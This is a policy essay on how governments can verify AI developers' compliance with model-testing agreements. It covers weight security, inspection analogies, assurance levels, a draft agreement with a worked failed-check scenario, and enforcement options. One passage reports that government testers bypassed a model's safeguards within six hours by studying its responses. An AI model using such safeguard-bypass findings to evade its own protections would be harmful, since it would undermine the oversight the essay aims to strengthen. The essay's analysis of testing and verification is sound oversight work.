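The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a scale for the security of weights in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attacker that a developer should be able to stop:

| Security level | Attacker | Rough budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker working alone | Up to $10,000 |
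| 3 | A criminal group, or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's hackers, on a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that a developer would need several years, and probably help from national security agencies, to reach the fifth level. It also recommended reducing the number of systems that hold copies of the weights and the number of people who can reach them. Lending a copy to a government increases both, and even a very secure second site adds some risk. If thieves have a 1 percent chance a year of succeeding at the developer's site and the same chance at the government's, the combined risk is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2 percent.

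Suppose hackers get into an AI developer's business systems through another firm's software and copy salary records and customers' contact details, but no weights. The developer could fairly say that it protected its weights better than its salary records. But because the hackers got only into the business systems, the incident wouldn't show how well the defences around the weights would resist a direct attack by a state.

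An intrusion like that should also worry the government's testers. If they had sent the company their list of working attacks by ordinary email, the list might have been easier to steal than the model.

Governments lose secrets too. In 2017 the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and within weeks criminals had built one of them into WannaCry, which locked computers in hospitals and companies around the world. Microsoft had already patched the flaw, but many organisations hadn't installed the update. The NSA couldn't recall the tools, just as a developer couldn't recall leaked weights. The NSA is also one of the agencies in charge of the American access framework.

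### Which inspection techniques carry over?

Most of what the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a host do has a counterpart in an AI company:

| In a chemical plant | With an AI developer | How well it transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Shroud equipment | Black out code; return a probe's score instead of activations | Well, if testers can check what the hidden part does |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Report only whether a score passes a threshold | Well for a final check, badly for exploring a new model |
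| Let inspectors pick some of the buildings | Let testers pick some of the logs, training runs or transcripts | Very well, if the developer fixes the full list first |
| Admit one inspector | Show records to one or two testers on site | Well for documents |
| Watch the exits | Cap and record the data that leaves | Well for weights, less well for activations |
| Offer another way to answer the question | The same | Very well |
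| Allow 108 hours before access | A delay of days | Badly |

Yes-or-no answers leak very little information, at most one bit each, or 125 bytes for 1,000 answers. But they don't show testers why a model failed. AISI's experts bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours by seeing how the model responded, which would have been nearly impossible with only yes-or-no answers.

The delay before entry transfers worst from chemical inspections to AI. Inspectors can wait at the gate because traces of a chemical can stay in a drain or a wall for a long time. But a developer can delete a checkpoint or change a setting in seconds, and an employee could carry a terabyte out of the building on a pocket-sized drive. For AI, the record of what exists therefore has to be in place before anyone asks to see it.

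The duty to offer an alternative needs no new technology and fits the disputes that testers have. A developer that won't release activations could run the testers' probe for them. A developer that won't let customers' conversations leave the building could let a tester read a random sample there, with names removed. Under the convention, inspectors are also supposed to start with the least intrusive method that might work and go further only if necessary. Testers who get a model for three to eight days can follow that rule only if the developer has prepared the deeper access before the test begins.

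## What would a checkable agreement contain, and what follows if a check fails?

Before a government and a developer draft an agreement, they have to decide how sure the government needs to be that the developer is keeping it. Comparing two hashes takes seconds but shows only whether two files match, while ruling out a hidden training run could take years of access to the developer's records.

### Four levels of assurance

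Brundage and colleagues describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. An auditor at the lowest level takes most of the company's statements on trust. At the highest, the auditor allows for the possibility that the company is trying to deceive them and has the money and skill to do it well.

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost | Ready |
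|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, with filters on or off | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety documents | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some access to internals, logs and staff | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked results; a deployed model that differs from the audited one | Problems outside the sampled areas; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
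| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and records | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Tampered monitoring equipment; collusion; compromised chips | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; attested hardware, surprise inspections and several independent teams | Small hidden training runs; secret versions without safeguards | Evasion methods nobody has thought of; unknown flaws in trusted cryptography | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

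The costs are rough estimates. The dates are from January 2026, and those for the upper three levels assume that someone first invests in the methods.

Today's access agreements are mostly at AAL-1. Testers query the model, often with its safeguards off, and rely on the developer to tell them which version they have. Confirming that the audited model is the deployed one is an AAL-2 task, and OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 did not indicate that the government testers could do it. Some tests are too short even for AAL-1, which takes at least a few weeks; AISI, for example, had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6.

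In other ways government testers exceed AAL-1, because they can use classified knowledge and put more effort into elicitation. METR's months-long study of Anthropic's research, which included staff interviews, came closer to AAL-2, but it wasn't part of a government agreement. The placement of government testing is rough because the scale also covers a company's security and management, which access agreements mostly leave out.

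Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. A government could probably afford AAL-2. Yearly audits of the five developers that have agreements with CAISI would cost $5 million at $1 million each, which is half the centre's allocation. AAL-3 audits would cost $15 million even at $3 million each, which is more than the entire allocation.

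### A model agreement

An agreement that aimed for AAL-2 could have seven clauses. The numbers in them are starting points for bargaining.

1. *Declaration.* The developer lists every model above an agreed level of capability, including those it uses only internally, and every version it plans to serve, such as compressed copies. A named executive signs the list and updates it within two days of any change.
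2. *Hash commitment.* When access begins, the developer gives the government hashes of each listed version's weights, software and settings. If it made one version from another, it also supplies the record of how.
3. *Access.* The two sides agree how long testers will have the model and what they will receive, including a version with safeguards off, unedited reasoning, the developer's own test results and permission to train the model. A developer that withholds something must offer another way to answer the testers' question. The government limits who can use the model, shares its access logs and accepts liability for leaks.
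4. *Retests.* Any change to the weights requires notice and a short screening test. If the score on an agreed set of tasks rises by 10 points or more, testers repeat the full capability evaluation. A looser filter requires only a new test of the safeguards.
5. *Spot checks.* From the day the developer loads its launch servers until six months after release, testers can request an attestation report from any server, use the service anonymously and choose logged answers to recompute. The developer waives any contract term that forbids benchmarking.
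6. *Disputes.* Testers tell the developer about a failed check the same day. The testing period stops until the developer explains, which it must do within two days. A mediator whom both sides chose in advance settles disagreements, and an unjustified refusal to explain counts against the developer.
7. *Publication.* Testers publish which version they tested, for how long, with what access and whether any check failed. The developer can correct factual errors and black out secrets but can't change the conclusions. Each finding lapses when the conditions it depends on change.

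The rule on refusals follows Brundage and colleagues, who want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds access without a good reason. They cite the standards for financial audits, under which an accountant who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one. Qualifying or declining is milder than an adverse conclusion, and may be fairer when a developer has a real secret to protect. The deadlines must be much shorter than the weeks START allowed for disputes over missile-test tapes.

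Developers would probably resist listing their internal models more than any other requirement, because the list would reveal their research plans. A government that couldn't get internal models listed could still sign the rest of the agreement, since the other clauses work for any model the developer declares.

### Thirty days and a failed check

Suppose a developer signs this agreement and plans to give a new model to its trusted partners on day 31. The hashes and scores in this example are invented.

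| Day | What happens | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer declares the launch version, a compressed copy, a version without trained refusals and an internal research model, and hands over their hashes | 1, 2 |
| 2–12 | Testers measure hacking skill with safeguards off, and the model solves 92 of 200 tasks (46 percent) | 3 |
| 13–19 | Testers attack the safeguards | 3 |
| 20 | Testers request attestation reports from all 400 launch servers; 280 report the declared weights, 9e41, and 120 report c7d3, which isn't on the list | 5 |

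On day 20 the testers know only that 120 servers hold something undeclared. It could be a newer checkpoint, the same weights in another format, or a different model. They notify the developer that afternoon, and the testing period stops.

On day 22 the developer explains that one of its teams had trained the model for three more days to fix mistakes in how it used software tools. Nobody had told the staff who keep the declaration. The developer adds the new checkpoint to the list, supplies the training log and gives the testers access. The testing period then resumes.

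The explanation is believable, but the extra training may still matter. The testers run the 200 tasks on the new checkpoint, again with safeguards off, and by day 24 it has solved 122, or 61 percent. The standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a 15-point gap would occur by chance less than once in 300 tries. Better tool use has also made the model better at hacking. The rise exceeds the 10-point limit, so the new checkpoint needs a full evaluation.

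The developer can delay the launch for that evaluation or release the version the testers have already examined. It chooses the tested version and reloads the 120 servers. The testers confirm that all 400 now match, and the launch goes ahead on day 33. The new checkpoint gets its own test and reaches customers later as an update. The testers' public report mentions the failed check and the correction.

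The developer has lost two days to an honest mistake. The consequences of such a mistake should be small, because staff who expect an accusation after every mismatch will be tempted to hide them. Without the check, the government would have published a score of 46 percent while some customers used a model that scored 61 percent.

Now suppose the developer refuses to explain the mismatch and puts the new checkpoint on all 400 servers on day 31. The testers can prove the mismatch, but they can't stop the launch. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out that the American framework gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

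### "After detection—what?"

Fred Iklé, an American strategist, asked in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961 what should follow when a country is caught violating an arms-control agreement. In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*, Roberts (2001) still considered this the fundamental question about compliance. Iklé (1960) had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a RAND study, that the risk of detection deters a country from cheating only if it also fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains.

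A developer could make the same calculation. Suppose launching an untested model early would earn it $500 million, and testers have a 90 percent chance of catching it. If the only consequence is bad publicity that costs $100 million, the expected loss is $90 million, so cheating is profitable. Even perfect detection would raise the loss only to $100 million. But if the government can also have the model withdrawn before it earns anything, the developer has only a 10 percent chance of earning the $500 million, so its expected earnings fall to $50 million. That is less than the expected $90 million loss from bad publicity, so cheating is no longer profitable.

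Iklé considered four consequences for a country caught cheating: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, military measures to restore the position the injured country would have had without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoring it. In an access agreement, the closest equivalent to restoring the earlier position would be withdrawing the model, and this is the consequence a voluntary agreement is least able to secure.

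### How the IAEA responds

The IAEA separates finding a violation from punishing it. Under its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director general, who passes it on to a board of 35 governments. The board calls on the country to correct the problem and informs the UN Security Council. If the country does nothing, the board can cut off the agency's technical help, ask for the return of material and equipment, and suspend the country's rights as a member. Only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every country, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

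This can take years. An Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. The board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the Security Council first imposed sanctions in December 2006. A country can also leave the agreement. When the agency demanded access to two suspected waste sites in North Korea in early 1993, the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Security Council asked it to reconsider, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

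The board also uses its discretion. South Korea admitted in 2004 that its scientists had enriched uranium and separated plutonium without telling the agency. The board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance.

An access agreement could copy the division of labour, with testers reporting that 120 servers held an undeclared model and other officials deciding what to do about it. The officials would have days rather than years to decide, so the parties to the agreement would do better to settle the response to each kind of failure before testing starts.

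### What a government can do under a voluntary agreement

The quickest response to a failed check is to publicise it. A government could say that the released model is not the one it tested, and customers, insurers and other governments could act on that. This works only if the testers are free to publish, and the American centre has stopped publishing its research. Officials may also hesitate to announce that a dangerous model is already in use.

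The government is also a customer, so it can make keeping the agreement a condition of its contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend audit requirements in public procurement, with stricter ones for health and defence. The threat of losing contracts would matter to a developer that sells a great deal to the government. It would matter much less if most of the developer's income came from companies and consumers, or if the government needed the model too badly to credibly refuse to buy it.

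Officials can also withdraw their help, including classified warnings about threats and advice on security flaws. But if the developer responds by ending access, the government will know less than before, as the United States did after New START's inspections and data exchanges stopped. Export controls are more forceful and don't depend on any access agreement. In June 2026, they effectively took two Anthropic models off the market.

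Laws against lying may be the most useful tool, because they apply even when the underlying promise is voluntary. Under American federal law, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years, whether or not the law required the statement. This is why the model agreement has a named executive sign the declaration. A developer that signs a list of four models while hiding a fifth has made a false statement, whereas a promise only to "collaborate" contains nothing that could be false. The hypothetical developer whose staff forgot to update the list would not have committed this crime, because it didn't lie knowingly.

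The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive claims to consumers, such as advertising a model as government-tested when the government tested a different one. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks from frontier models, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation for large developers. Under securities law, a developer that told shareholders about its government testing while evading it would risk a lawsuit. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic's prospectus for its share offering already warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

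False statements can have large consequences. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies, including using false statements about emissions to import cars, and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. But Volkswagen had to certify its cars' emissions before it could sell them, whereas an AI developer can stay silent unless an agreement or a law requires it to make a specific statement.

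### The European Union's power to evaluate

Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model without the developer's consent. It can do so to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate serious risks across the Union. It can appoint independent experts and demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. If the Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

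The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum fine is €1.5 billion. In the earlier calculation, that fine would outweigh the gain from an early launch even if testers had only a 50 percent chance of catching it.

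But these powers don't guarantee a test before release, because the Act doesn't provide for routine evaluations by the AI Office before launch. American and British testers may therefore see a model first under a voluntary agreement. Even with a legal right to demand a model, the AI Office needs staff who can tell whether they have received the right weights.

### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed another voluntary agreement, a two-page document. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to 'self-police' AI development* gives its title as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign it.

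*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the board should receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to write these measures into law. According to Duball, the White House announced no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called the commitment "morally binding".

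It had no dates at first. The president's task force on AI, the Super Intelligence Force, had its first meeting in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that it told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". In early December the White House published deadlines agreed with the six companies, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

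| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and announce when it will introduce technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt basic in-house standards for the controls and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check compliance |

The deadlines are easier to check than the original promise because anyone will be able to see whether a company has announced a plan. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could hire an auditor on 31 December and receive no findings for a year. An auditor with access to staff and logs could do much of the work of AAL-2, including confirming that the deployed model matches the tested one. Whether any auditor does so will depend on the contract the company offers.

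### Who judges the result?

An auditor that a developer hires and pays has a reason to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. At AAL-3, they want someone other than the company to pay the auditor. They also propose a body to supervise auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms.

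A government laboratory doesn't need developers' fees, but it can come under political pressure. According to ABC News, critics of CAISSI's informal reporting line to the White House fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has been filling in. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

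Three senior CAISSI staff would answer to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed. The December deadlines came out of a meeting with the companies that Kratsios also attended. An official who has helped negotiate a voluntary arrangement has some reason to want it to look successful, and might not welcome a report of a failed check.

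Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists wants federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the standard. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they don't rely on developers' money because their sponsors restrict outside work. The federation admits that another reviewer would take time and resources. The centres also get much of their funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be better at catching technical mistakes than at resisting a determined administration.

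The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a proposal to rely on new private assessors, suggests that the government could assess models itself. It argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. That argument is weaker if the testing staff report to the White House. Having the British and American institutes test the same version of a model would help, because an official in one country would find it harder to suppress a result that the other country could publish. Both governments would have to let the institutes share their findings.

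### Voluntary agreements or binding rules?

Supporters of voluntary agreements can argue that they are quicker to change than laws. Officials and developers can rewrite a memorandum in weeks, whereas a law may be out of date by the time it passes. House Speaker Mike Johnson, quoted by Duball, said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier congressional report on AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the September commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it leaves other questions unanswered.

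Companies may also be more candid when access is voluntary. Anthropic showed METR internal forecasts and test results that no American law required it to share. If every disclosure could lead to a penalty, a company's lawyers would have good reason to give testers only what the law required. A government with the power to block a model can also abuse that power, for instance by favouring a friendly company. That worry is more serious when the public can't see the rules, as Conner notes is the case under the current American framework.

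One argument for binding rules is that the developer with the most to hide can refuse to sign a voluntary agreement, or leave when a test goes badly. Competition adds to the temptation, because a developer that waits for a retest may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. A legal duty on all developers would remove that disadvantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues against letting the industry police itself and expects the worst outcomes from a few unrestrained companies racing for customers and investment.

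Some developers agree that voluntary promises aren't enough. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed mandatory independent testing. The requirement would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and made by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would let the government block or deter the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. It also warns against overly broad powers.

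In November, Anthropic's chief executive went further and outlined legislation with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and controls on the overall pace of development (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The limits on self-improvement might require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a pause and thinks responsible companies can lead others by example, but he no longer thinks that is enough.

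The embedded evaluators may be the part of the plan that helps verification most. Amodei's earlier essay proposed giving them the kind of access employees have, and Anthropic has since voluntarily begun working with some. People who attend meetings and see internal tools are much more likely to hear of an undeclared model than testers who are given access to a model through a programming interface. The evaluators would still need to be free to report what they found.

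*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have been received coolly outside Anthropic. Karpf notes that Anthropic was already winning the race it wanted to slow, so its rivals have grounds to suspect its motives. A rule that benefits the company proposing it can still be a good rule, but the benefit is a reason for someone outside the company to write the details.

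A mandatory test can still be ineffective. The proposal that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release but wouldn't let it block the release, and the developer could launch without a finished evaluation if CAISI missed a deadline. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as the agency's staff and tools allow. A centre with $10 million a year might not finish its evaluations in time.

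Congress could also make only part of the arrangement binding. It could require developers to declare their models and allow spot checks, with penalties for lying. Because test methods change every few months, it could leave the tests to agreements that developers and the government can revise. Developers would keep some say in how testers examine a model, but they could no longer avoid scrutiny by declining to sign.
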